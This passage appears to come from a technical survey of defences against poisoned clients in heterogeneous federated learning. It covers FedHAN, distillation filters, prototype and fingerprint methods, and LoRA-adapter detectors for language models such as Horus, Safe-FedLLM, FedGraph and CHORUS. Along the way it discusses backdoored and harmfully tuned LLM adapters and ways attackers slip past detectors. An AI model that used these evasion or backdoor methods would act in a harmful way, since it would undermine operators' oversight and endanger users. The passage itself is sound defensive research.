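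1. The client trains its submodel and returns an update for the parameters under its mask.
2. The server fills the remaining entries with the values it last stored for the same client.
3. It builds a reference for that client from the global updates. For the entries the client has just trained, it uses the global update of the round in which the client received its model. For the others, it keeps the older reference values.
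4. The client's suspicion score is the distance between its filled update and its reference.
5. A clustering algorithm called DBSCAN looks for separate groups or isolated points among the scores. If it finds any, k-means divides the scores into two clusters, and the server removes the clients in the higher one.

In symbols, client i's filled update in round j is

ḡⱼ,ᵢ = g in the entries where the mask is 1, and ḡⱼ₋₁,ᵢ in the entries where it is 0

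Here g is the update that has just arrived. The reference ǧⱼ,ᵢ is computed the same way from global updates, and the score is ‖ǧⱼ,ᵢ − ḡⱼ,ᵢ‖.

Suppose a network has four parameters. A client once trained all four, and its stored values for the last two are 0.8 and 1.0. It now has less memory, so it trains only the first two and reports 0.9 and 1.1 for them. The reference is (1.0, 1.0, 0.9, 0.9).

| Client's new report | Filled update | Score |
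|---|---|---|
| Honest: (0.9, 1.1) | (0.9, 1.1, 0.8, 1.0) | 0.20 |
| Reversed: (−0.9, −1.1) | (−0.9, −1.1, 0.8, 1.0) | 2.84 |

The individual reference avoids the worst effect of zero-padding. The server never compares a small client's missing entries with fresh values from a larger client, so being small does not by itself increase its score.

The stored values help only if the client has trained those parameters before. If the client's width never changes, the server's cache keeps its initial values for the parameters the client doesn't train. When a client does have older values, they count in full towards its score, regardless of age. When FedHAN averages updates, however, it gives filled entries a fifth of the normal weight and reduces that weight by a further 10% each round.

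The score still grows with the size of the client's network. If every trained entry differs from the reference by 0.1, a client with four entries scores 0.20 and one with eight scores 0.28. A client with the full network would score 2.2 times as high as one with a fifth of the parameters, even if both were honest. If DBSCAN detected the gap, k-means could flag the honest clients with the largest networks. Dividing the score by the square root of the number of trained entries would remove this effect.

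FedHAN also stores an update, a set of weights, a mask and a reference for every client. With 1,000 clients and 10 million parameters, that comes to 40 billion numbers, not counting the past rounds it keeps for repairing the model. After removing poisoned clients, the server returns to an earlier global model and retrains from there, estimating some of the remaining clients' updates to save time.

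Wang and colleagues state a theorem that honest clients have lower expected scores than clients that reverse their updates. But their proof is about the prediction error that FLDetector uses, not the distance that FedHAN calculates, so the case for FedHAN depends on its experiments.

### FedHAN against older detectors

The detection test used 50 clients, 10 of them poisoned, and the server updated the model after every 10 reports. Detection began in round 50. Wang and colleagues compared FedHAN with FLDetector and with FoolsGold, an older method that evaluates clients by how similar their updates are.

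Their results table and their text disagree about which error rate is which. The table labels FedHAN's figures for backdoors on handwritten digits as 15% false positives and 5% false negatives, while the text gives 15% false negatives and 5% false positives. The accuracy figures help to decide between them. With 10 poisoned clients among 50, accuracy should be

1 − 0.2 × miss rate − 0.8 × false alarm rate

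For FLDetector under the backdoor attack on CIFAR-10, the two error rates are 0.78 and 0.17. If 0.78 is the miss rate, accuracy should be about 0.71. If it is the false alarm rate, accuracy should be only 0.34. Wang and colleagues report 0.75, so the text is probably right. The match is not exact, and in a few cases the table's labels fit slightly better, including FedHAN's own result for backdoors on CIFAR-10. Following the text, these are the miss and false alarm rates:

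| Images | Attack | FoolsGold | FLDetector | FedHAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Backdoor | 31% / 44% | 15% / 11% | 15% / 5% |
| Handwritten digits | False labels | 43% / 36% | 32% / 11% | 12% / 7% |
| Clothing | Backdoor | 67% / 15% | 41% / 10% | 14% / 5% |
| Clothing | False labels | 64% / 22% | 30% / 11% | 21% / 13% |
| CIFAR-10 | Backdoor | 83% / 32% | 78% / 17% | 12% / 8% |
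| CIFAR-10 | False labels | 81% / 33% | 71% / 15% | 31% / 14% |

Against a third attack, meant to cause general damage, FedHAN made no mistakes on any of the three datasets, and the older detectors did almost as well.

The accuracy figures make the detectors look better than they are, because 40 of the 50 clients are honest and a detector that flagged nobody would score 80%. On CIFAR-10, FLDetector scored 75% under both the backdoor and false labels, which is below that baseline. FedHAN scored 87% and 82% respectively. At the rates in the table, FedHAN would flag about seven poisoned clients and six honest ones in the CIFAR-10 test with false labels, so nearly half of its flags would be wrong.

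The table does not show how much mixed architectures weaken FLDetector, because Wang and colleagues include no run in which all clients train the same network and everything else is unchanged. FLDetector did much better in its original tests, where all clients trained the same network and reported in every round. In the FedHAN test, many reports were late or missing, which could weaken FLDetector even without mixed architectures. Wang and colleagues also do not explain how they applied FLDetector to updates of different sizes, and padding could have made its results worse.

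The clients in the test probably differed only mildly in architecture. Their widths followed a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Under Wang and colleagues' rules, clients with widths above 0.25 and up to 0.5 hold half of the global parameters, and those with widths between 0.5 and 0.75 hold three quarters. Nearly all clients would therefore have had one of these two sizes, in about equal numbers. Honest clients' scores would have differed by only about 22% because of size, and around 25 clients would have held the parameters that the smaller ones lacked. The test does not show how FedHAN would perform with very small and very large clients together, or when most of the clients holding some part of the network are poisoned.

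### Nested submodels and secure aggregation

Alam and colleagues list FedRolex, HeteroFL, FjORD and Federated Dropout as compatible with secure aggregation, because the server needs only sums to update the model. Each client can enter zeros for the parameters it was not assigned and mask its whole update. The server can then divide each entry of the sum by the number of clients to which it assigned that parameter.

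This takes away part of the benefit for weak devices. A client with half the units in each layer holds about a quarter of the weights, but would have to mask and send as many values as the full network has weights. Alternatively, the server could run the protocol separately for each part of the network, including only the clients that hold that part.

In either case, the sum protects a client less when few others hold the same parameters. If only one client has the full network, all the others contribute zero to the outer parameters, so the server can read that client's update to them from the sum. If three clients hold them and two are poisoned, the attackers can recover the honest client's update by subtracting their own contributions from the change in the global model. An operator that wants to protect its clients should therefore require that a minimum number of clients hold each parameter.

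Poisoning is also easier to see in the sum when few clients hold the parameters. In the earlier example of group sums, honest updates had a standard deviation of 0.5 and the poisoned one was 3 below their average. With three clients, the poisoned update shifts the average by 1.0, or 3.5 times the average's own standard deviation. The server could notice this shift without seeing any individual update, but it gets only one sum of the outer parameters per round, so it would have to compare that sum with those from earlier rounds. It could not run FedHAN on these sums, because FedHAN stores and scores each client's update separately.

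## Comparing clients by their predictions

If every client classifies the same public images, the server can compare their predictions image by image, even when the clients use different network architectures. The server can also train its own model on those predictions, a technique known as distillation, so it never has to combine the clients' parameters.

### One round of FedDistill

Roux, Zimmer and Pokutta (2024), in *On the Byzantine-Resilience of Distillation-Based Federated Learning*, studied a simple version of this approach, which they call FedDistill. A round has four steps:

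1. The server sends its current model to the clients, and each client trains it on its own data.
2. Each client runs its trained model on a shared set of public inputs, which need no labels. For each input it sends the server one probability per label.
3. The server averages the clients' probabilities for each input.
4. The server trains a new model on the public inputs, with the averages as the target labels.

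The server retrains its model from scratch every round because the clients' first predictions are poor. When Roux and colleagues kept training the old model instead, it never became accurate.

Step 1 gives every client the same parameters, so in this version all clients must still use the same architecture. *Cronus* (Chang, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2019) had already removed that restriction. Its server returns the averaged probabilities instead of a model, and each client trains its own network on those probabilities and its private data.

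### Why the possible damage has a limit

A client that reports parameters can send any numbers. Probabilities must lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and the server can reject anything else. The Euclidean distance between two sets of probabilities is therefore at most √2, which occurs when each assigns probability 1 to a different label.

Let α be the share of poisoned clients, H the average of the honest predictions for an input and B the average of the poisoned ones. The server trains on (1 − α)H + αB, which is α‖H − B‖ away from H. For the usual measures of error, the gradient is a matrix multiplied by the difference between the target and the model's own prediction. A change in the target therefore changes the gradient in proportion:

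‖gradient with honest clients only − gradient with all clients‖ ≤ Cα‖H − B‖ ≤ √2 Cα

The constant C depends on the server's parameters and the public inputs, but not on what the clients send.

Suppose five clients classify one picture, and client E is poisoned:

| Client | Cat | Dog | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
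| E | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average of A to D | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Average of all five | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

E's prediction is 1.16 away from the honest average, so it moves the overall average by a fifth of that, 0.23. No prediction could have moved it by more than 0.28. Cat is still the most probable class in the server's target.

Even with this limit, poisoned clients can still change the label. If D is also poisoned and sends the same prediction as E, the average becomes (0.42, 0.12, 0.46), and the server learns to label the cat as a ship. In general, if a share α of the clients is poisoned, they can change the winning label only if that label's lead over some other label in the honest average is less than α/(1 − α). This threshold is 0.25 when one client in five is poisoned, so only pictures that are difficult for the honest clients are at risk. It rises to 0.82 when nine in twenty are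 poisoned, which puts most pictures at risk unless the honest clients' predictions are very confident.

The limit also disappears if clients send raw scores, the numbers a network converts to probabilities, because these can be arbitrarily large. The server can restore the limit by converting the scores to probabilities before averaging.

### Naive and designed attacks

Roux and colleagues compared FedDistill with plain parameter averaging, using 20 clients and the CINIC-10 images. Plain averaging collapsed when 10% of the clients sent random noise instead of parameters. FedDistill's accuracy fell only from 80.2% to 76.9% when 45% of the clients were poisoned and all gave the same random label to each image.

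These are two different attacks, and the averaging had no protection. A limit on the length of updates would also have bounded the damage, but predictions have the advantage of a built-in limit, which the operator doesn't have to choose or adjust during training.

FedDistill was much weaker against attacks designed for predictions. With nine of the 20 clients poisoned, two such attacks reduced its accuracy, LMA to 54.6% and CPA to 45.9%. If such attacks are expected, the server needs a better method than plain averaging.

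Cronus filters the predictions for each public input separately. It finds the direction in which the clients' predictions vary most, discards the predictions farthest from the average in that direction, and repeats this once. Poisoned clients have to push their predictions the same way to move the average, which increases the variation in that direction. In the example with five clients, the direction of greatest variation runs roughly from cat to ship, and E's prediction is far from the average in that direction.

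In Chang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, models trained with Cronus had an average accuracy of 80.1% without an attack and 78.0% under the strongest attack tested, with 15 of the 31 clients poisoned. A single poisoned client reduced the accuracy of plain parameter averaging from 88.4% to 11.3%. Without an attack, Cronus was about eight percentage points less accurate than plain averaging, but still more accurate than clients that trained alone, which reached 66.8%.

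### ExpGuard adds a memory

A filter that treats every picture separately cannot tell that the same client keeps giving odd answers. ExpGuard, the defence that Roux and colleagues propose, combines the evidence from all public inputs and from earlier rounds:

1. For each input, the server finds the direction of greatest variation, as Cronus does, and measures how far out each client lies.
2. It combines these distances into one outlier score σ per client.
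3. It multiplies the client's previous weight by e^(−σ).
4. It uses the new weights to average the predictions.

If an honest client scores 0.1 in every round and a poisoned one scores 0.5, the honest client has 1.5 times the poisoned client's weight after one round, 7.4 times after five rounds and 55 times after ten.

These are the accuracies on CINIC-10 with nine of 20 clients poisoned:

| Attack | Plain average of predictions | Cronus's filter | ExpGuard |
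|---|---|---|---|
| Same random label | 76.9% | 76.6% | 78.8% |
| LMA | 54.6% | 71.1% | 77.4% |
| CPA | 45.9% | 65.9% | 79.2% |

When Roux and colleagues made the LMA and CPA attacks stronger by disguising them, accuracy with ExpGuard fell to about 73%, slightly below the accuracy with plain averaging.

All the clients in these tests had the same mix of data, drawn from the same source as the public inputs. With uneven data, ExpGuard's memory of past scores could reduce the weight of honest clients. A hospital with unusual patients might score 0.3 in every round while the others score 0.1, and after ten rounds it would have about a seventh as much weight as each of them. ExpGuard never flags clients, so the study gives no miss rate or false alarm rate. An operator could use the weights to decide which clients to investigate, but would have to choose a threshold and test it first.

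### Do mixed networks change the result?

Chang and colleagues tested clients with different architectures, using shopping records and fully connected networks with zero to three hidden layers. In a group of 16 clients with four of these architectures, average accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 88.4% to 89.6% in groups where all 16 used the same one. Clients without a hidden layer gained the most from joining a mixed group. They reached 70.1% when four of them trained together and 78.1% when twelve clients with larger networks joined them. Part of this gain came from the larger group having more data.

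No client in these mixed groups was poisoned, so the results show that networks with different architectures can learn from one another, but not whether the filter can still detect an attacker among them. Mixing architectures does not by itself prevent poisoning from reducing accuracy. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Logits Poisoning Attack in Federated Distillation*, poisoned 20% of the clients in a system with three architectures, where clients share predictions about their own data. Accuracy on house numbers fell from 58.1% to 46.6%, but they did not test any defence.

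Yu, Zhu and Hu (2024), in *Logit Poisoning Attack in Distillation-based Federated Learning and its Countermeasures*, propose a defence that compares clients label by label:

1. For each label, the server averages a client's raw scores over the public inputs with that label.
2. It clusters the clients' averages and assumes that the largest cluster is honest.
3. It calculates the cosine between each client's average and the centre of that cluster.
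4. It gives each client a weight proportional to e^(cosine/T), then averages the client's weights over all labels. The temperature T controls how severely the server treats disagreement.

Suppose seven honest clients have a cosine of 1 and three poisoned ones have a cosine of −1. With T = 1, the poisoned clients get 5.5% of the total weight. If their cosine is 0.5 instead, they get about 21%, not much less than the 30% they would have without a defence. Lowering T to 0.1 reduces this to 0.3%, but it would reduce the weight of an honest client with a cosine of 0.5 just as much.

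Yu and colleagues report that accuracy stayed close to normal in three distillation systems with 30% of clients poisoned. They tested only handwritten digits and one small network. Two steps of the method could cause problems when clients vary more. For example, if honest clients fall into clusters of 25%, 25% and 20%, a poisoned cluster of 30% is the largest, even though most clients are honest.

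The other difficulty is that raw scores can differ even when the predicted probabilities are the same. A network that gives three labels the scores (2, 0, −2) and one that gives them (12, 10, 8) produce identical probabilities, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. The cosine similarity between the two lists of scores is 0.16. Two honest networks with different architectures could differ in this way, so a server with mixed clients should compare probabilities.

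### Sharing the average features of a class

Clients can also share prototypes. A prototype is the average of the features that a client's network calculates for its own examples of one label:

c = (1/m) Σ f(x)

Here m is the number of the client's examples with that label, and f(x) is the list of features for example x. The server averages the clients' prototypes for each label and sends the averages back, and each client trains its network to produce features close to the average for each example's label. This method needs no public data. The networks can differ if their feature lists have the same length, and training towards the shared prototypes gradually gives each position in the list the same meaning for all clients.

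Comparing prototypes removes one source of differences between honest clients, which is how many examples of each class they have. A client with 90 cats and ten dogs can have similar prototypes to a client with ten cats and 90 dogs. *PPFPL* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses this to look for false data among organisations whose data differ. Two servers, which must not collude, compare encrypted prototypes by cosine similarity and reduce the influence of clients that deviate. The prototypes are encrypted because at least one published attack can reconstruct training data from them.

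Comparing prototypes works better when more of a client's data is poisoned. Suppose bananas have features near (0, 1) and apples near (1, 0). If half of a client's "bananas" are really apples, its banana prototype is (0.5, 0.5), which has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the honest one. If 5% are apples, the similarity is 0.999, and ordinary variation would easily hide the difference. A few triggered examples could also change the average too little to notice. *BAPFL* (2025) describes a backdoor attack designed for systems that share prototypes.

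### Fingerprints and similarity tables

*LiBRA* (Tijani, Jiang and Liu, 2026) has each client make its own test inputs, so that the server can compare what the models compute without any public data. All clients start from the same random patterns, ten for each label. Each client adjusts every pattern to raise the score its model gives to the pattern's label. It then records the model's scores for all labels and averages them over the ten patterns.

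With ten labels, this gives a table of 100 numbers, which Tijani and colleagues call a fingerprint. The server runs Krum or a related method on the fingerprints instead of the parameters, which number 4.9 million in the largest network tested. In tests on clothing images and CIFAR-10, the fingerprint versions withstood every attack that the original methods withstood. Under a backdoor attack, fingerprints ranked poisoned clients almost exactly as well as full parameters did.

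The fingerprint has the same size for every network, but Tijani and colleagues tested only groups in which all clients had the same architecture and the same mix of data. Different architectures may reach very different maximum scores, which would make the fingerprints of honest clients look far apart. A poisoned client could also send a false fingerprint, a problem they leave to future work. Their clients still upload their parameters for averaging, so the server could recalculate a suspicious fingerprint, but only by inspecting that client's model.

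USD-FL, a 2025 detector, compares clients' raw scores on reserved data and flags clients whose scores are too far from the others'.

Another option is to compare relations between inputs, because these do not depend on what any single feature means. Suppose two networks produce these features for three pictures:

| Picture | Network with two features | Network with three features |
|---|---|---|
| Cat 1 | (1, 0) | (2, 1, 2) |
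| Cat 2 | (4, 3) | (11, 10, 2) |
| Dog | (0, 1) | (1, 2, −2) |

The server cannot calculate a distance between (1, 0) and (2, 1, 2). But in both networks the cosine is 0.8 between the two cats, 0 between the first cat and the dog, and 0.6 between the second cat and the dog, so the two similarity tables are identical. The size of each table depends only on the number of pictures, and the order of the features does not affect it or the values in the table.

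The runtime detector based on representational dissimilarity compares tables of this kind, but its low error rates come from tests with one architecture per task. Real networks will not agree as closely as the two in the example. For detection to work across architectures, the tables of honest clients with different architectures must be closer to each other than to those of poisoned clients. An experiment could measure this by training several architectures on the same data, first without an attack and then with one.

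### What the server gives up

Prediction sharing needs public inputs that resemble the clients' own data, and these can be hard to find even in a laboratory. For CIFAR-100, Roux and colleagues tried two other image collections and got poor accuracy with both, so they used the clients' training images as the public set, which a real system could not do. The public set must also be trustworthy. *Unveiling Backdoor Risks Brought by Foundation Models in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2023) shows that it can carry a backdoor to every client.

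If the public inputs are clean, a client whose model has a backdoor can give normal predictions on all of them, so comparing predictions would not expose it. Clean inputs should also make it harder for the backdoor to spread, because the server never receives the client's response to the trigger. The backdoor could still spread, since *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) passed hidden behaviours from one language model to another through clean data. FedDistill, Cronus and Yu and colleagues' defence were tested only against general damage, so those tests provide no evidence on detecting backdoors.

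The server also has no access to the parameters, so it cannot measure the length of an update, examine the final layer or run the model on new inputs. It cannot tell whether a model produced the predictions, because a client can invent them.

Predictions reveal less about a client's training data than parameters do. Chang and colleagues tested whether a server could tell if a particular shopping record was in a client's training set. The server was right 77.1% of the time when it saw the client's parameters and 54.6% when it saw only predictions, compared with 50% for random guessing.

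An operator can also hide the individual predictions with secure aggregation, since a plain average needs only their sum. The server then cannot check that each client sent valid probabilities, so the limit on damage disappears unless clients prove that they did. At the speed Lycklama and colleagues measured for their range proofs, a client would need about a minute per round to produce the proofs for 10,000 pictures with ten labels. ExpGuard would not work in such a system because it has to see each client's predictions.

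Without that protection, a server can use a client's predictions to train a copy of that client's model. *Quantifying and Defending against the Privacy Risk in Logit-based Federated Learning* (2026) proposes that clients alter their predictions slightly before sending them, to make copying harder. A detector would then have to distinguish these changes from poisoning.

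## Comparing clients by low-rank adapters

Instead of predictions, clients with different networks can also share low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small additions to their layers. Each client freezes its own network's weights and trains a pair of narrow matrices alongside some of them. These matrices form the adapter and are all the client sends to the server. The server no longer needs public inputs, but it has to compare parameters again.

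### What a client sends

A layer with d_in inputs and d_out outputs has a weight matrix W with d_out rows and d_in columns. The adapter changes it to

W′ = W + BA

A has r rows and d_in columns, and B has d_out rows and r columns. The rank r is small, often 8. If the layer has 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, W holds 16.8 million numbers, while A and B together hold 65,536 at rank 8. Training usually starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, as *WinFLoRA* (2026) describes, so BA is zero and the network initially behaves as it did without the adapter.

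Adapters do not make clients fully comparable. A has as many columns as the layer has inputs, so at rank 8 it is an 8 × 27 matrix for a layer with 27 inputs and an 8 × 64 matrix for one with 64. The size of B likewise depends on the number of outputs. Clients may also choose different ranks, for example when a stronger device can train a larger adapter.

### Horus looks for poisoning in A

Horus, from *Heterogeneity-Oblivious Robust Federated Learning*, is the most direct attempt to detect poisoned clients across unrelated networks. Its clients put adapters only in the first and last layers because adapters in the middle layers varied too much between clients.

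The paper also finds that A is steadier than B. In the example it plots, the five largest of A's eight singular values made up more than 90% of the total throughout training, and this share was always lower for the two poisoned clients than for the honest one. In B, the shares fluctuated for all three clients and sometimes overlapped. The plot includes only one honest client, though the paper reports the same pattern in its other settings.

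The usual starting values, zero for B and random for A, explain part of this steadiness. If G is the gradient for the whole weight matrix, the gradient for A is BᵀG, so A cannot change while B is zero. *SEQR* (2025) cites theoretical work showing that B dominates the adapter's update and that a frozen random A should perform about as well as a trained one. But the A matrices in Horus cannot have stayed random, because a random A in a wide layer has eight nearly equal singular values, and the top five hold only about 63% of the total. Training had probably already changed A a good deal, perhaps during the ten passes each client makes over its own data before the first round.

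Horus scores each client by the spectral entropy H of A and the share R₅ held by its five largest singular values, two measures that inspectors also apply to full updates. These are their values for two spectra of rank 8:

| Spectrum | Singular values | H | R₅ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.08 | 0.625 |
| Concentrated | 10, 4, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.53 | 0.90 |

The server can calculate both for any width of A. It combines them as

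S = λ |(1 − R₅) − μ_R| + (1 − λ) |H − μ_H| / σ_H

Here μ_R and μ_H are the round's averages of 1 − R₅ and H, σ_H is the standard deviation of H, and λ sets the balance. If nine clients have the concentrated spectrum, one has the flat spectrum, and λ is 0.5, the flat client scores 1.62 and the others score 0.18 each.

Entropy contributes 1.50 of the 1.62. It enters the formula in standard deviations, while 1 − R₅ enters as a plain fraction that cannot exceed 0.375 at rank 8, so R₅ has little influence unless λ is close to 1. In the paper's tests, a λ of 0.7 worked best against attacks that concentrate their changes and 0.3 worked best against attacks that scatter them, but a server would not know in advance which kind to expect.

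The server discards clients whose score is above the round's 95th percentile and averages the remaining adapters. It pads them with zeros to a common shape but averages each entry only over the clients that have it. If one client's row of A is (3, 6, 9) and another's is (5, 4), the result is (4, 5, 9). This avoids averaging the 9 with a padded zero, but the columns of a convolutional layer still don't have the same meaning as those of a recurrent one.

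Horus also gives more weight to clients whose main direction of change agrees with the previous global direction. The paper describes this as protection against reversed updates, but the formula uses the absolute value of the agreement, so reversing an update does not reduce its weight.

### One rejection in every round

The main test had ten clients per round, some with convolutional and some with recurrent networks. Two of the ten were poisoned from round 20 of 200 onward. The researchers ran six attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and clothing images, with three degrees of uneven data for each dataset, which made 54 settings. Horus had the highest accuracy in 49 settings and the second highest in the other five. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy ranged from 33.7% to 57.4% and was on average 2.73 percentage points higher than that of the best competing method in each setting.

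These gains cannot come from removing both attackers, because Horus removes exactly one client per round. With ten different scores, only the highest is above the 95th percentile. Even if Horus always removes a poisoned client, the other one stays, so the miss rate is 50% and the poisoned share of the average falls from 20% to 11%. Before the attack starts, Horus removes one honest client per round, a false alarm rate of 10%. A cutoff at the 80th percentile would remove two clients, but choosing it requires knowing how many are poisoned.

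The paper reports accuracy only, with no miss or false alarm rates, so it doesn't show how often the removed client was a poisoned one. A comparison on CIFAR-10 under one of the attacks gives an indirect idea:

| Version of Horus | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Detection from A | 48.4% |
| Detection from B | 37.6% |
| Detection from A and B | 39.8% |
| Detection from A, without the weights for agreement | 45.4% |

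The paper says B performed poorly because its instability makes the server discard too many honest clients. But a fixed percentile discards the same number of clients whichever matrix the server uses. With B, the server must have discarded the wrong client more often, which still supports using A.

The table also shows that Horus's advantage does not come from detection alone. Its weights for agreement contributed 2.9 points, more than its 0.6-point lead over the strongest competitor in the same setting, a layer-by-layer filter called LASA, which reached 47.8%.

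The older detectors were also at a disadvantage. To run them on mixed networks, the researchers padded the clients' models to a common shape, which can make honest clients look unusual. Sharing fewer layers also helped by itself. Accuracy rose by 12.9 points when clients shared the complete weights of only the first and last layers instead of all layers. A fairer comparison would give every detector the same adapters and have each remove the same number of clients.

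None of the six attacks used a trigger. They all aimed to lower general accuracy, so Horus has no reported results against backdoors.

### A probe trained on known attacks

Adapters are far more common in language models than in mixed image networks. *ProtegoFed* (2026) calls LoRA the mainstream method for federated instruction tuning, in which clients use their own examples to teach a model to follow instructions. These clients normally share one frozen base model, so their layers have equal widths and only the adapter ranks may differ.

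Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FedLLM*, use this common basis to train a detector in advance:

1. The operator simulates clients that train on ordinary conversations and clients that train on harmful ones, and labels their adapters accordingly.
2. For each adapter, it records how far the B matrices in the model's first layer have moved from their starting values. It joins these changes into one vector x and scales x to length 1.
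3. It trains a linear classifier, called a probe, that calculates s = σ(a·x + c). The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and a and c are the learned parameters.
4. During federated training, the probe scores the real clients. A score of 0.8 or more counts as malicious.

The server then reduces the weight of suspicious clients instead of excluding them. If the clients selected for a round have a very low average weight, the server skips that round.

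Tao and colleagues' probe uses the adapter matrix B, which Horus avoids as too unstable. The two findings are compatible because Horus uses the spread of singular values across different networks, without prior knowledge of what an attack looks like, whereas the probe detects a direction learned from labelled examples on one base model.

Safe-FedLLM has three versions, which require different access:

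| Version | What the probe reads | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Client level | The finished adapter, averaged with the client's earlier scores | Each update and a lasting identity |
| Step level | The adapter after each of ten local training steps | Intermediate steps, which clients normally do not send |
| Shadow level | Each step of a second adapter that the client trains only for inspection | The same, plus the client's cooperation |

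The shadow adapter's steps are level 6 measurements, so a poisoned client can falsify them by training the shadow adapter on clean data. The shadow adapter also doubled the reported graphics memory, from 20.6 to 41.2 GB, but added only five minutes to the usual training time of 2 hours and 35 minutes.

In the tests, the attackers wanted the model to answer harmful requests. There were ten clients, three of them poisoned, and the server drew three per round. The table shows how often the finished model gave a safe answer to a harmful request, judged by matching phrases:

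| Defence | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, no poisoned clients | 90.8% | 97.7% |
| Plain averaging | 51.7% | 60.8% |
| MultiKrum | 60.2% | 72.9% |
| FLAME | 52.5% | 77.9% |
| Safe-FedLLM, client level | 84.4% | 69.0% |
| Safe-FedLLM, step level | 88.9% | 70.4% |
| Safe-FedLLM, shadow level | 91.9% | 97.9% |

Only the shadow version restored safety on both models. On Qwen, the other two versions did worse than MultiKrum and FLAME with this combination of data, but better than both with the other three combinations.

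In tests on Llama with 20% to 50% of clients poisoned, Tao and colleagues report that the client-level version missed no poisoned updates and flagged between 2.5% and 17.2% of honest ones. The shadow version misclassified less than 1% of the steps of either kind. The client-level percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 60 updates, which is what three clients per round would send in 20 rounds, so they probably describe only the start of a 100-round run. Tao and colleagues found that the share of correct flags fell later, as the global model moved away from the one the probe had learned from. The client-level and step-level versions therefore stop updating their weights after round 20, so a client that becomes poisoned in round 21 would keep its good record.

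Tao and colleagues trained and tested the probe on different samples from the same collections of conversations, so their results provide little evidence of how it would perform on unfamiliar kinds of attack. They also did not test backdoors with triggers.

### Whether a probe transfers to another model

Tao and colleagues expect a probe trained for one base model to work poorly on another, even when the training data are identical, but they give no figures for this. They advise retraining or adapting the probe. If the models' layers have different widths, the probe cannot take the new adapters as input without some conversion, because it has one learned weight for each number in B. An operator with five base models would need five probes, each with its own set of labelled attacks.

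A probe may fail even on the same base model if clients start with a different random A from the one used in the probe's training runs. While B is still zero, the gradient for B is GAᵀ. Suppose a layer has two inputs and one output, the rank is 1 and G is (3, 1). If A starts at (1, 0), the gradient for B is 3. If A starts at (−1, 0), it is −3, so the same data push B in the opposite direction. This is consistent with *Safe-FedLLM*, which requires clients to use the same random starting values as those runs but acknowledges that this may be hard to guarantee in practice.

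### Detecting poisoned adapters without labelled attacks

If nobody can collect examples of the attack in advance, the server can compare the clients' adapters with each other. *FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) builds on the idea behind STAR-FL that poisoned clients resemble one another more than honest ones do. The server links two clients if the cosine between their adapter updates exceeds 0.8. It then describes each client by how many links it has, how often it lies on the shortest path between two others, and how close it is to the other clients in the network. A clustering algorithm keeps the majority group and rejects the outliers.

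If six honest clients resemble no other client and four poisoned clients all resemble one another, each honest client has no links and each poisoned client has three. The server keeps the six honest clients because they all have the same number of links. A single poisoned client would also have no links, so it should pass as honest.

Chen and colleagues tested up to four poisoned clients among ten, with five kinds of backdoor in Llama 2. FedGraph caught 95.5% of the poisoned clients and flagged 2.3% of the honest ones, while FLAME caught 19.0% of the poisoned clients and flagged 49.5% of the honest ones. (The paper gives FLAME's average catch rate as 15.9%, but the five results average 19.0%.) With very uneven data, FedGraph's catch rate fell to 85.3%, and to 56.3% for one backdoor.

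These figures are hard to apply elsewhere because training seems to have damaged the models badly. In a test of ordinary text quality, plain averaging produced a perplexity of about 256,000. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, and guessing evenly among Llama 2's 32,000 tokens would score 32,000. FedGraph's 353 was far better but still poor. A detector's error rates might be quite different if the models had trained normally.

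Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, judge an adapter by what it does. Their detector, CHORUS, is for organisations that exchange adapters directly, without a server. It runs two tests on each adapter a client receives:

- **Imitation.** The client shows the model an example in which a request containing an unusual word receives a refusal, then asks another question containing that word. A model with a refusal backdoor copies the refusal more readily. The word does not have to be the attacker's trigger. All clients that received the adapter vote on the result.
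- **Memory.** The client collects refusals that the model produces without such an example. It then measures how much showing one of them in the prompt raises its probability. A model that has memorised the sentence already gives it a high probability, so the increase is small compared with the increase in the client's own model.

The tests of CHORUS used 16 clients with three neighbours each, and one client was poisoned with a backdoor that makes the model refuse requests. CHORUS caught every poisoned adapter in four combinations of model and data, and flagged between 0.1% and 4.7% of the honest ones. Without a defence, the backdoor worked 48% to 63% of the time at the attacker's neighbours. With CHORUS it worked at most 2.2% of the time, which is about as often as a clean model refuses. Training took three to four times as long, and the tests did not cover other kinds of backdoor.

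Biswas and colleagues compare this with AlignIns, which flagged 34% to 37% of honest adapters. Much of that rate follows from how they adapted AlignIns. As with Horus, each client rejected one adapter per round, and it had only three to choose from. The 15 honest clients would therefore reject 15 adapters per round, of which at most three could be the attacker's, so at least 12 of the 42 honest adapters (29%) had to be wrongly flagged.

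*FedLNS* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026) also does not need labelled examples of attacks. It compares changes in the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside a language model. Clients must train and send those layers, so the method does not work when they send only A and B.

Comparing clients also becomes less useful when poisoned examples are spread thinly over all of them, because there may be no clean majority to compare with. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) cites an experiment in which such examples made up less than 10% of the training data, yet the backdoor worked more than 85% of the time and existing federated defences failed to catch it. To address this problem, *ProtegoFed* looks for the poisoned examples in the clients' data instead of inspecting their updates.

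### Checking A and B together

An adapter changes the network only through BA, the product of its two matrices, but many servers handle A and B separately. *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (2026) finds that checking them separately can miss harm that appears only in their product. Horus calculates its detection score from A alone and the Safe-FedLLM probe uses only B, so neither checks the product.

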